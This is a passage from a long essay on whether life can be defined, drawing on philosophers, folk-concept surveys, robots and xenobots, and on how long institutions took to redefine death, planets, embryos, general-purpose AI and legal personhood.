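In 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Joyce reported a harder case, two RNA enzymes that built each other from four shorter pieces of RNA. They doubled in number about every hour for as long as the researchers supplied more pieces. When several variants competed for the same pieces, new combinations arose and took over. The molecules copied themselves with inheritance, variation and selection, but Joyce didn't call them alive, because they couldn't develop new functions. Being "capable of Darwinian evolution" is therefore a matter of degree, and the definition doesn't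 specify how much is enough.

Definitions based on self-maintenance don't require reproduction, so they count mules as alive even though mules are usually sterile. The simplest version requires metabolism, which means taking in matter and energy and using them to keep going. Fire does something similar. A flame consumes fuel and oxygen, keeps its shape while its molecules are replaced, and can spread.

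Defenders of self-maintenance can answer that a living cell makes its own parts, including its membrane, and a flame doesn't. This excludes fire and also viruses, which have no metabolism of their own. But it raises a question about *Rickettsia*, a bacterium that biologists count as alive even though it can live only inside other cells. People also depend on other organisms, for food, so "self-sustaining" seems to be a matter of degree as well.

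These exceptions are real, but they are a small part of what people have to classify. Dogs, oaks and gut bacteria are alive under nearly any serious definition, and rocks and cars are not.

### Machery's dilemma

In *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life* (2012), the philosopher Machery argues that there is a reason these definitions fail. He says "life" expresses either a folk concept, the everyday notion behind people's judgements about what is alive, or a scientific concept. In his view, the folk concept is impossible to define and the scientific one is pointless to define.

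His argument about the folk concept draws on psychology. If people carried definitions in their heads, it would be hard to explain why they recognise typical members of a category faster than atypical ones. They would also take longer to process a concept whose definition contains another concept. Murder is roughly intentional killing, yet experimenters found that people process "murder" as quickly as "kill".

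Psychologists disagree about what concepts are instead. They might be collections of typical features, memories of particular examples, small theories or stored perceptions. Under all of these accounts, there is no feature that people require every member to have. A philosopher could still look for a definition that matches most people's judgements and discard the rest as mistakes. But there are many ways to choose which to discard, and each would give a different definition.

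Machery accepts that scientists could define life, but they would end up with several definitions, because researchers in each discipline need one for a different purpose. Researchers on the origin of life need a permissive definition that covers things simpler than any modern cell. People who write artificial-life programs should want a strict one, since meeting a loose definition would not be impressive. A definition based on evolution suits a laboratory where researchers can watch molecules change, but not a spacecraft with a short mission. The Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, looked for signs of microbial metabolism.

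No discipline can prove its definition of life correct without assuming that it is the discipline that really studies life. Combining the definitions doesn't help either. Requiring a thing to meet all of them would probably admit only the undisputed cases, and requiring only one would add another definition to choose from.

Several philosophers have replied that a definition can be useful without being the only one. In *Is defining life pointless?*, Bich and Green (2016) defend operational definitions, which they judge by their role in research. In *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life*, Schoenmakers (2023) reviews this and similar proposals. In one of these, Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers argue that NASA's wording is useful because it is vague, which lets chemists and biologists who understand "self-sustaining" differently still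 use it to talk to one another. Astronomers who study planets around other stars need a narrower definition. Their evidence is mostly limited to the spectrum of a planet's light, so they look for gases that carbon-based organisms would be expected to produce.

Alba Amilburu and colleagues object that such practical definitions can't separate life from non-life in general or explain what life is. Schoenmakers answers that biologists have explained a great deal about living things without a unified theory of them. Machery himself is sympathetic to letting each discipline use its own definition. The remaining dispute is largely about whether giving several definitions, each for its own purpose, counts as defining life.

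A definition of life that works for one field's purposes should count when assessing the claim about the singularity. A hospital, a space agency and a synthetic biology laboratory could each have a workable standard without sharing one. If Machery is right that the folk concept of life has no strict definition, that was already true in 1900, so the singularity can't be the cause.

Machery also shows that a word can have borderline cases and still be definable. He invents the word "flog" for anything that is blue and square. "Flog" has a good definition, but nobody can say whether a turquoise square is a flog, because "blue" is vague. Similarly, biologists could agree on a definition of life and still disagree about viruses.

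### Cleland's case for waiting

The philosopher Carol Cleland thinks that attempts to define life are premature. Before chemists had a theory of molecules, nobody could have correctly defined water. Alchemists called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or strong water, and a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid *aqua regia*, or royal water. Chemists later discovered that water is H2O and that the acids are different substances, which they could not have learned by arguing about the word "water".

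We may be in the alchemists' position with life. All known life has a single origin, so biologists can't tell which of its features are necessary for life and which it merely inherited from a common ancestor. Another molecule might serve the same function as DNA, for example. Cleland worries that a definition based on one example would lead scientists to overlook unfamiliar life. She recommends using tentative criteria instead and paying close attention to anything that fits them badly.

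Abbott and Persson see a catch-22 in waiting to define life until other forms of it are found. Researchers need those forms to build a definition, but they may need a definition to recognise them. Abbott and Persson doubt that studying anomalies fully solves this, because scientists' definitions influence what they investigate. The wait could also be long. Even life on Mars might be related to ours, because meteorites have carried material between the two planets. Synthetic organisms so far are not independent examples either. Syn-3.0, a synthetic bacterium reported in 2016, is a heavily modified version of a parasite of cattle and goats.

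The comparison with water also assumes that living things share a hidden structure that can be discovered, but they may not. Gold atoms all have the same number of protons, but games share no such defining feature, and life could be more like games.

If Cleland is right, however, a singularity could make life easier to define. She thinks we have too few examples of life to define it well yet, and a period that produced many new kinds of living thing would help to supply them. They would be imperfect evidence, since their designers would know about existing life and probably borrow from it. But an organism built on a different chemistry would at least show that life doesn't require the familiar one.

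### What ordinary people count as alive

Machery inferred from general theories of concepts that the folk concept of life is indefinable. Beisbart and Reuter examined the concept directly in *What Is the Folk Concept of Life?*, using four online studies of English-speaking adults.

In the first study, 102 people named up to three features of living things, and they mostly named things they can see organisms do. Growth was the most common answer, given by 47 percent of participants, followed closely by breathing. Only about a tenth mentioned cells or other materials. The second study asked what percentage of living species have each of ten features. About two-thirds of participants said that all living species are made of cells, and about as many said that all are made of organic matter. Only around half said that all species reproduce or grow. In the third study, participants said they would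 be more surprised by a living species without cells than by one that took in no nutrition or hadn't evolved.

The fourth study is the most relevant to new technology. Participants read about an entity that scientists had found or made, and that lacked one of three features: cells, reproduction or nutrition. They generally agreed that an entity could be alive without reproducing or taking in nutrition. They were divided about an entity without cells, with 52 percent leaning towards calling it alive, 36 percent leaning against, and the rest neutral. The pattern was much the same whether scientists had found the entity or made it.

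Beisbart and Reuter conclude that people treat life much as they treat water, as a natural kind with an underlying nature that scientists can investigate. This partly answers Machery, since it makes the folk concept more orderly than he suggested. But the studies didn't find any feature that most people consider necessary, as he would have predicted.

The way participants were selected also favours Beisbart and Reuter's conclusion. In the last three studies, they excluded about half the participants for failing screening questions, such as how many species can do complex mathematics, because they wanted people whose idea of life was roughly the one that biologists study. When everyone in the second study was counted, the share who said that all living species have cells fell to 52 percent. The results therefore describe people who already broadly accept the scientific picture. The results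 also may not hold in other languages and cultures.

### Robots as a new category

Robots test the folk concept of life differently, because they can behave like living things without being made of cells. In 2012 the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues published an experiment in which 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. At the end, an experimenter interrupted a game and put Robovie in a closet while it objected.

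In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings and could be a friend. They thought it deserved fair treatment, but also that people could buy and sell it and that it shouldn't vote. The 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to treat it as a social being. Some children described it as something between living and non-living.

Kahn and colleagues have proposed that humanlike robots may become a new ontological category, a basic kind of thing that is neither living nor non-living in the current sense of those words. The experiment suggests this but doesn't establish it. A child who says "in between" after a short and rather upsetting game may have a new category, or may be unsure which old one applies. Children's ideas about life also change a great deal as they grow up.

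If the proposal is right, it counts against the claim that life will become undefinable. People who put robots in a third category can keep "living" for organisms and use another word for Robovie, as they might if robots became common.

### Classifying by overall resemblance

Abbott and Persson suggest giving up the search for features that every living thing must have. They use Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which members of a category have overlapping similarities but no single feature common to all. Solitaire is a game even though it has only one player, because it resembles other card games closely enough.

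To try this on life, Abbott and Persson chose 32 entities. Seventeen were organisms that biologists ordinarily call living, from humans and zebrafish to bacteria that live inside other cells. Eight were ordinarily called non-living, such as snowflakes, clay crystals, memes and prions, which are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. The remaining seven were ambiguous, including sperm, red blood cells and several kinds of virus. They then collected about 30 criteria, such as metabolism, genes, movement and natural selection, from textbooks and research papers, and scored each entity 1 or 0 on every one.

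A clustering program grouped the entities by how similar their scores were. One of the two main groups contained all the undisputed organisms, and the other contained all the undisputed non-living things. The program put sperm and red blood cells, which met 14 or 15 criteria, with the organisms, and viruses, which met 12 or 13, with snowflakes and clay. Such a small difference is a weak reason to separate sperm from viruses, particularly when some scores were debatable. For example, a mature human red blood cell contains no genes, but genes controlled its development.

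Next they tested whether the criteria could predict which entities were alive. When they counted all the ambiguous cases as non-living, either feeding or homeostasis was enough by itself to classify all 32 entities correctly. But a standard statistical classifier got only 14 right when the ambiguous cases were counted as living, fewer than the 24 it would have got by calling everything living. The low score may have more to do with fitting many overlapping criteria to a few cases than with anything about life.

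The perfect result also needs caution, because the same two people chose the entities, scored them and decided which were alive. Still, it illustrates how a simple rule can be enough for familiar life once someone has decided whether to count viruses and sperm as alive. More facts about viruses don't seem to settle whether they are alive. In an informal poll of 40 biologists at Lund University, Abbott found an almost even split on that question.

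New forms of life are harder to classify. The broad criteria most likely to apply to them, such as order and adaptation to the environment, were poor guides to which familiar things are alive. When ambiguous cases were counted as living, having genes had a correlation of 0.83 with being alive, while order had a correlation of only 0.15. Snowflakes, for example, are very orderly but not alive. But an alien organism might have no genes, so a definition that works well for today's organisms could work badly for new ones.

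Abbott and Persson would respond by updating the scores and criteria as new entities appear. This is sensible, but resemblance alone doesn't determine which criteria should count for more, so someone would still have to decide that for a case like the self-repairing robot.

### Sixty-eight experts and three language models

Another way to judge whether life can be defined is to see how much experts' definitions differ. For *What Lives?* (2025; published in *Biological Theory* in 2026), Bender, Kofman and colleagues asked researchers in biology, physics, computer science and other fields to define life in at most three sentences, or to argue that it can't be done. They analysed 68 answers.

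Bender and colleagues then had three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, rate how well each pair of definitions agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. They averaged the ratings, used a clustering program to divide the definitions into eight groups, and had one of the models name and summarise each group.

| Group | Definitions | Shared idea |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 24 | Life processes information and acts to preserve itself |
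| Dissipative self-organising systems | 21 | Life uses energy to stay organised inside a boundary |
| Self-replicating thermodynamic systems | 8 | Life reproduces while staying out of equilibrium with its surroundings |
| Self-sustaining dynamic patterns | 4 | Life keeps recreating the conditions for its own existence |
| Pragmatic definitional scepticism | 4 | Definitions are tools for particular research questions |
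| Informational self-replication | 3 | Life is information that copies itself |
| Perceptual categorisation | 2 | The line between living and non-living depends on the observer |
| Dynamic relational process | 2 | Life is movement and exchange, and requires other life |

Two overlapping groups contain two-thirds of the definitions, which suggests more common ground than the usual complaint about endless definitions implies. When Bender and colleagues read the answers themselves, without AI, they listed only seven experts as opposed to a strong definition.

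But the definitions would have very different consequences for machines. The computer scientist Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a co-author of the study, defines life as a kind of self-modifying computation that could exist entirely on a computer. The biologist František Baluška defines life as "Living Cells and All Their Constructs". Taken literally, this might include an AI system, but only as something made by living things, like a teapot.

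Fifty-four percent of the definitions treated life as a matter of degree. The biologist Daniel McShea, for example, guesses that earthworms are probably very alive, viruses much less so, hurricanes only a little, and rocks negligibly.

Bender and colleagues chose the experts themselves, and 41 of the 68 worked in the United States, so the percentages don't represent biologists in general. Two of the definitions were the team's own. The groups also depend on which model compares the definitions. The three models' ratings correlated fairly well, at 0.73 to 0.81, but the models produced between 7 and 11 groups, and all three agreed on whether to put two definitions together for only 54 percent of pairs. The summaries also contain small errors. In the supplement to the published version, Bender and colleagues list 25 members of the largest group that one model found on its own, but the model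 counted themes out of 23 when it analyzed that group.

They conclude that life is better understood as a continuous landscape than as a set of separate categories. This goes beyond their evidence, which concerns the wording of definitions. Two experts could word their definitions differently and still classify every case the same way, or use similar words and disagree about viruses. Asking all 68 experts to classify the same robots, viruses and synthetic cells would better test how much they disagree.

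Experts still disagree about how to define life, and even about whether a definition is possible or useful. *Defining Life*, published by Kofman, Adami and colleagues in July 2026, presents an email discussion in which many of them debated these questions.

### Bongard and Levin's continuum

Two of those 68 experts are the roboticist Josh Bongard and Michael Levin, the biologist who expects the old criteria for life to fail within a couple of decades. They argue that engineering is making the division between living things and machines obsolete. In a 2021 paper, they argued that the usual contrasts fit only twentieth-century machines. Newer machines can learn, and engineers can use evolution to design them. Engineers can also now build with living tissue.

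The best-known example comes from Bongard and Levin's own work. They and their colleagues used a computer program that simulates evolution to help design xenobots, small clumps that people then assembled entirely from frog cells. Xenobots can move around in a dish, and in 2021 the group reported that they could also sweep loose frog cells into piles, some of which grew into new xenobots.

Other hybrids combine living tissue with electronics or software. Bongard and Levin argue that engineers could build a series of intermediates between an ordinary animal and an ordinary robot, with steps so small that any dividing line would be arbitrary.

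Xenobots make "machine" harder to define than "life". They consist of living cells that use energy, so they are alive by most definitions. Whether a living thing can also be a machine, as Levin holds, is unsettled. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he advises readers never to hire an orthopaedic surgeon who doesn't think the body works like a machine, or a psychotherapist who does. The better description depends on what someone is trying to do.

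A self-copying robot without cells would challenge definitions of life more seriously, as would a long series of hybrids with fewer and fewer cells. Even then, a category can be defined along a continuum. Wind speed is continuous, but meteorologists call an Atlantic storm a hurricane when its sustained winds reach 74 miles per hour. The threshold is partly a convention, and a storm at 73 can do nearly as much damage, but the rule lets people issue warnings.

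Life is more complicated than wind speed because a hybrid could score high on metabolism and low on reproduction. People would need to choose which measures to use and where to draw the line, and they might choose differently for medicine than for astrobiology. Bongard and Levin give a good reason to expect no single natural boundary, but they don't give a good reason to think people will be unable to set useful ones.

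### Alive, conscious and owed moral concern

The claim about life seems urgent partly because calling something "alive" can suggest that it has experiences and that people have duties towards it. Whether something is alive is a separate question from either of these. Wheat is alive, but few people think that it feels anything or that harvesting it wrongs it. A patient under deep general anaesthesia is alive and probably has no experiences, but the surgeon still has important duties towards that patient.

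The evidence on how people define life supports treating life and consciousness as separate. None of the roughly 30 criteria for life that Abbott and Persson collected mentions consciousness. In Beisbart and Reuter's second study, under 5 percent of all participants thought that every living species is conscious, and consciousness also scored low on their other measures.

People also seem willing to attribute experiences to things without cells. In a 2024 paper, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that about two-thirds of 300 US residents saw some possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. Many of the children who met Robovie attributed feelings and a right to fair treatment to it, but not a right to liberty, and they could do this without first deciding that it was alive.

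Some experts tie life to the mind. In the survey by Bender and colleagues, the philosopher and computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic equates life with cognition, and the psychobiologist Martin Picard includes expressions of consciousness in his definition. If life is cognition, a capable AI system might already be alive, or close to it. Even if it were alive in this sense, it might process information without experiencing anything.

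Neither being alive nor being able to feel automatically entitles something to moral concern. Some environmental ethicists extend moral concern to every living thing, while other philosophers limit it to beings that can feel. They can agree about which things are alive and still disagree about what anyone owes them. If researchers found good evidence that an AI system could suffer, those who base moral concern on feeling would have reason to protect it, whether or not biologists called it alive.

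## How long society has taken to redefine its categories

Hospitals, laboratories and courts can each use a definition of life that suits their purpose, but someone has to write those definitions. The best evidence on how long that takes comes from older categories that a new technology or discovery disrupted. The redefinition lag here runs from the first well-known hard case to the date a recognised authority adopts a new standard. Both dates involve some judgement, and for several of the cases below an earlier starting date is just as defensible.

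### Death after the ventilator

The definition of death is the closest precedent, since a rule for when someone has died also determines when that person is still alive. Until the 1950s, doctors pronounced death when the heart and breathing had stopped for good. The brain needs blood from the heart, and the lungs need signals from the brain, so when any of these organs failed the others soon followed, and nobody had to say which mattered most.

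Mechanical ventilators allowed a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped working. In 1959 the French physicians Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described patients in this state, which they called *coma dépassé*, or a state beyond coma. According to *Brain death*, a clinical overview, such a patient had no brainstem reflexes or measurable electrical activity in the brain, and could not breathe without the machine. The patient was still alive by the old test, which relied on the heartbeat.

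In 1968, a Harvard committee chaired by Henry Beecher proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death and listed tests for it. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, traces the proposal mainly to practical concerns, such as the burden on families and the cost of keeping these patients on machines. The proposal also helped transplant surgeons, because organs deteriorate once circulation stops, and a donor declared dead under the new criterion could be kept on a ventilator until the operation.

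Kansas passed the first statute recognising brain death in 1970, at the request of the University of Kansas transplant programme. It gave two definitions of death, one based on circulation and one on the brain, and explicitly mentioned transplants. Critics worried that a patient might count as dead sooner if someone wanted the organs. Other states wrote their own versions, and by 1980 several model laws were in use, so a patient could in principle be legally dead in one state but not in another. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, published that August, offered a single text for all states. It defines a person as dead if either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly ceased. Clinton counts 37 states that now have the act, and *What happens in the brain when we die* reports that brain death is legal death in all 50.

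The first criteria therefore came after nine years, the first statute after 11 and a national model after 21. The last figure is the fairest measure for society as a whole, though Kansas had a legal answer a decade earlier.

Doctors didn't wait for an agreed definition of brain death before transplanting organs. *Brain death and postmortem organ donation* records a successful transplant of kidneys from a *coma dépassé* patient by the mid-1960s, before the Harvard criteria existed. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain haemorrhage, about 20 hours after he reached the hospital. His family had not consented and sued for wrongful death. The surgeons won in 1972 on the grounds that Tucker had died before the operation. This was the first time an American court accepted a neurological definition of death, and it applied that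 definition to an operation performed before any American statute had adopted one.

The legal scholars Alexander Capron and Leon Kass made the eventual agreement easier by separating four levels at which people can define death: the basic concept, a general physiological standard, the criteria doctors use, and the specific tests. They thought legislators should work at the second level and leave the concept to philosophers and the tests to doctors. The uniform act largely follows this advice. It names no tests, as *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death* points out, and the American Academy of Neurology issued guidelines in 1995 and revised them in 2010 and 2023 without any change to the act.

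The act's drafters deliberately avoided the philosophical question because they feared that an answer would cost them support. The philosopher Robert Veatch wanted to equate death with the permanent loss of consciousness, while some opponents held that only the physical destruction of the whole brain counted as death. The act took a position between these. The neurologist James Bernat objected that it never explained how its two standards were related, and that a standard of death has to work in every case.

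Bernat's worry seems better founded now than it did in 1981. Doctors can't reliably test every function of the entire brain, and better resuscitation has made it harder to say what is irreversible. More families are also challenging the diagnosis in court. The Uniform Law Commission began revising the act in 2020 but could not agree, and it paused indefinitely in 2023. Clinton concludes that the next revision will have to address the philosophical questions. That may be true, but people have used the category of brain death for more than half a century without agreeing on what it means. The old act remains in force, and *Death pluralism* counts at least 83 countries with protocols for determining brain death.

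### A planet in thirteen months

Astronomers were much quicker. In July 2005 Mike Brown and colleagues announced an object beyond Neptune, later named Eris, which they thought was larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, Eris seemed to be one too. Astronomers had never written a formal definition of a planet because they had little need for one with only nine familiar examples.

The International Astronomical Union, which names objects in space, already had a 19-member committee on how to define a planet, but its members couldn't agree. In August 2006, a smaller committee proposed that a planet is any body that orbits a star, is massive enough for gravity to make it round, and is not itself a star or a moon. That would have given the solar system 12 planets immediately and probably many more later. Astronomers at the union's meeting in Prague objected, and eight days after the proposal they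 voted for a stricter rule, which excludes Pluto and Eris because it also requires a planet to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit.

Only a few hundred of the union's roughly 10,000 members voted, and some planetary scientists still reject the result. The rule also applies only to the solar system, although astronomers had by then found well over a hundred planets around other stars. But the delay harmed no one, since astronomers went on observing Eris under a provisional label, 2003 UB313.

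The figure of 13 months also somewhat understates how long astronomers took. They found the first object of this kind after Pluto and its moon in 1992, and in 1999 the union felt obliged to deny that it planned to demote Pluto. Counted from 1992, the lag was 14 years. Eris was the first of these objects that nobody could leave off the list of planets while keeping Pluto on it.

### The embryo outside the body

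In July 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born after in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in the laboratory. British law had rules about pregnancy and children, but none about an embryo in a dish. The following year an ethics board advising the US government suggested that research on such embryos should stop at 14 days. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit, and in 1990 Parliament made it law and created a licensing authority. The law came 12 years after Brown's birth and 21 years after Robert Edwards and colleagues reported, in 1969, that they had fertilised human eggs outside the body.

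Warnock's committee wrote that questions about when life or personhood begins mix facts with moral judgements, and went straight to how people ought to treat an embryo. Its 14-day limit on embryo research falls roughly when the primitive streak appears, a faint line that marks where the body will form. After that, the embryo can no longer split into twins. Days are also easy to count. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed any research on embryos, and many people still do, but a laboratory can follow the rule without taking a side.

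Before Parliament legislated on embryo research in 1990, doctors and scientists had voluntary oversight. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up an authority that inspected clinics and approved projects, though it had no legal power. That same year a bill to ban the research won a large majority in an early House of Commons vote and failed only because it ran out of time. A short lag is not always better, since Parliament would probably have banned the research, rather than allowed it, if it had settled the matter quickly.

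The 1990 act described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but in 1997 scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell without fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court held that the act did not cover cloned human embryos, so no law stopped anyone from implanting one. Parliament banned this within three weeks. In 2003 the country's highest court decided that the act had covered cloned embryos all along, because its purpose was to protect live human embryos however people made them. Parliament removed the reference to fertilisation in 2008.

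The amended act defines an embryo, more or less, as a live human embryo. This definition is circular, but it works in practice because the people who apply it can nearly always recognise an embryo.

### Models of embryos

Embryo models, which researchers grow from stem cells without an egg or sperm to study early development, are the exception. In 2014 a team at Rockefeller University showed that human stem cells confined to small discs arrange themselves into layers like those of an early embryo, and later models resemble real embryos much more closely. Limits based on days of development don't help much with these models, since a model can skip stages or start at one that an embryo takes a week or more to reach. In 2017 John Aach and colleagues at Harvard proposed basing limits on morally important features, such as those that might allow the model to feel pain.

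In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many countries use, instead divided embryo models into integrated ones, which include the cell types that form the placenta and other supporting tissues, and non-integrated ones, which don't. It called for stricter oversight of integrated models because they seemed to have more potential to develop. Counting from the 2014 experiment, this change took seven years.

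The new distinction between simpler and more complex embryo models lasted four years. BioNews' *Event review ISSCR Embryo Models Working Group summary of findings and recommendations* reports that experiments had made it harder to sustain, and that some models classed as simpler had developed quite advanced structures. In August 2025 ISSCR (2025) dropped the distinction when it revised the section on embryo models, leaving the rest of the guidelines unchanged. Every three-dimensional model now needs a scientific reason, a planned end point and suitable oversight, and nobody may try to grow one to the point where it could survive outside the womb. BioNews' *Complexity without ethics* defends the old distinction because it at least gave a reason for treating some models more cautiously than others.

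Of these cases, this one comes closest to a category that repeatedly fails. Yet laboratories had guidelines to follow throughout those four years, and the society could replace one part without revising the rest. The guidelines are not law, and the legal answers differ. Australia's regulator decided in 2021 that one kind of model, the iBlastoid, was an embryo under Australian law, whereas the society treats all of them as models.

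### General-purpose AI in European law

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems largely by their intended use, so software for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model that can screen applicants, write poems and fix software has no single intended use. OpenAI's GPT-3 was already such a model in 2020, but the problem became much harder to ignore when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022.

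A week later the member states agreed on a position that mentioned general-purpose systems but postponed most of the detail. The European Parliament proposed fuller rules in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal that December. The member states gave final approval in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release and almost four years after GPT-3's. Developers' obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could not start enforcing them until August 2026.

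The EU could act quickly because legislators were already working on the AI Act when general-purpose models became a hard case for it. It also helped that the negotiators didn't try to define general intelligence. The act vaguely describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of different tasks. If training a model took more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk and gives its developers extra duties. The Commission can change this threshold without a new act.

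The computing threshold may have to be lowered. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every six months, then a year later a developer could match a model at the threshold with a quarter of the computing and escape the presumption. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for these models and preferred self-regulation.

Meanwhile, regulators used existing laws. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT under privacy law for about four weeks in spring 2023, until OpenAI made changes. The authority didn't need a category for general-purpose AI, but privacy law could address only some of people's concerns.

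### Laws that say AI is not a person

American states have started to decide some questions about AI before a difficult case comes up. Idaho was the first, in 2022, when it ruled out personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Its law took effect months before ChatGPT was released. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports that the legislator behind the law warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

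| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI and other nonhuman things | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Began as a ban, became a general definition of "person" | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies personhood to 11 kinds of thing, including AI | Law since May 2024, under challenge in court |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI and machines from "person" | Law since April 2026 |
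| Oklahoma | Denies personhood to AI | Passed the House 94 to 2, then stalled in 2026 |
| Ohio | Declares AI nonsentient and denies it personhood | In a House committee; lapses at the end of 2026 unless passed |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Similar bills | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Denies personhood to AI | Announced in September 2026 |

Summaries of these laws often overstate them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts North Dakota among the states that have closed the question, but Liebman explains that legislators there removed the prohibition before passing the bill. The same survey also lists Tennessee's bill as pending, when it had been law for two months.

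Tennessee's bill is the most relevant to life because it originally included a definition of it. Its Senate sponsor, Mark Pody, argued in a statement that states have a responsibility to "clearly define what life actually is" (Tennessee House GOP, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the first version defined life as what distinguishes animals from inorganic matter, including the ability to grow, reproduce, function and keep changing until death. The reproduction criterion was a problem for mules, which are usually sterile, and it is unclear whether the definition covered plants.

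On 6 April 2026 the Senate deleted all of this and left one rule, that "person" in Tennessee law doesn't include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. FastDemocracy dates the bill's enactment to 28 April, about 15 months after legislators introduced it. The Senate may have made the cut partly because the first version also defined "human being" throughout the state's laws to include every embryo from fertilisation. The legislature found that it could do what it wanted about AI without defining life.

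Legal personhood has never depended on being alive. Liebman explains that, on the leading theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, which is why companies and ships can be persons. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) expressly leaves the status of companies and municipalities unchanged. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that states with laws against AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people, so legislators are deciding whom the law should protect and who should be liable when something goes wrong, rather than applying a single test of what is living or might one day become a person. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, told reporters that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026)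 reports that the Kentucky proposal would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

The Ohio bill goes further by declaring as fact that no AI system possesses consciousness, self-awareness or "similar traits of living beings". It would also bar AI from marrying, owning property or running a company. A legislature can decide how courts treat a machine, but not whether the machine feels anything. In a survey cited by The Regulatory Review, the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

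None of the laws and bills in The Regulatory Review's survey has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. The article suggests making legislators vote again after ten years, or whenever a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Britain did something similar for animals by creating a permanent committee on sentience. A legislature can repeal a law that has no review clause, but someone first has to find the time and the votes. The Nonhuman Rights Project instead challenged Utah's law in court in January 2025. Davis, writing for the group, quotes its complaint that the law is an attempt "to mandate legal conclusions". The case was still pending in June 2026.

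### The lags side by side

| Category | Case it couldn't sort | First replacement | Adopted standard | Lag | Lag from an earlier start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death (US) | *Coma dépassé*, 1959 | Harvard criteria, 1968 | Uniform act, 1980 | 21 years | 28 years, from the spread of ventilators around 1952 |
| Planet | Eris, July 2005 | Roundness rule, August 2006 | Astronomers' vote, August 2006 | 13 months | 14 years, from a similar object in 1992 |
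| Embryo in research (UK) | First IVF birth, 1978 | 14-day limit, 1979 | Act of Parliament, 1990 | 12 years | 21 years, from fertilisation outside the body in 1969 |
| Cloned embryo (UK) | Dolly, 1997 | Ban on implanting, 2001 | Court ruling, 2003 | 6 years | |
| Embryo model | Stem cell discs, 2014 | Limits based on features, 2017 | ISSCR guidelines, 2021 | 7 years | |
| General-purpose AI (EU) | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Member states' position, December 2022 | AI Act, May 2024 | 18 months | 4 years, from GPT-3 in 2020 |
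| Legal person (Idaho) | No accepted case yet | Bill, 2022 | State law, 2022 | Adopted in advance | |

Without Idaho, the median lag is six and a half years. The lags depend heavily on the starting date chosen. With a different one, Pluto, the quickest case, would have taken longer than the British law on embryos.

Working out a definition took very little of this time. The Harvard committee took less than a year, Warnock's took two, and the ISSCR's working group on embryo models took about one. Most of the delay came before anyone with authority took up the problem, or while legislators argued about whether to accept the answer. Nine years passed between *coma dépassé* and the Harvard report, and six between Warnock's report and the act.

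### Why some cases were quicker

A single recognised authority helps. Astronomers could define a planet with one vote of their union, whereas the US definition of death had to pass through state legislatures one at a time. But Britain also had a single Parliament and took 12 years to legislate on the embryo, while the EU took 18 months even though it needed the agreement of its Parliament and most of 27 governments. Having a process already under way seems to matter at least as much. The astronomers' union already had a committee on planets when Eris was discovered, and EU negotiators already had a draft law when ChatGPT was released.

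The astronomers acted quickly partly because no one's life or livelihood depended on whether Pluto was a planet. But high stakes don't always cause delay. Kansas acted because surgeons feared lawsuits, and the British Parliament banned the implanting of cloned embryos in under three weeks because almost everyone wanted it to. Delay is more likely when people with a lot to lose disagree, as they did over embryo research.

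The most reliable shortcut was to adopt a working rule without settling the theory behind it. The drafters of the uniform act did this, as did Warnock's committee and the negotiators of the AI Act. People who disagree about the soul can still agree on a 14-day limit for embryo research. But such a rule gives little guidance when a new case falls outside it, and the old disagreement returns when someone tries to revise it, as the Uniform Law Commission found between 2020 and 2023. A working rule is still usually worth adopting, especially if the body in charge can easily change the details, as neurologists can with their tests and the European Commission can with its threshold.

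Beecher proposed new criteria for death but opposed writing them into statutes, because he thought that law made while "any situation is changing so rapidly" would hold medicine back. His concern was reasonable for badly drafted laws, and the embryo models show how quickly a sensible distinction can become outdated. But without a statute, the surgeons in Virginia and the Tucker family had to wait four years to learn what the law was. A rule that is easy to amend partly avoids both problems.

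### What these cases can't show

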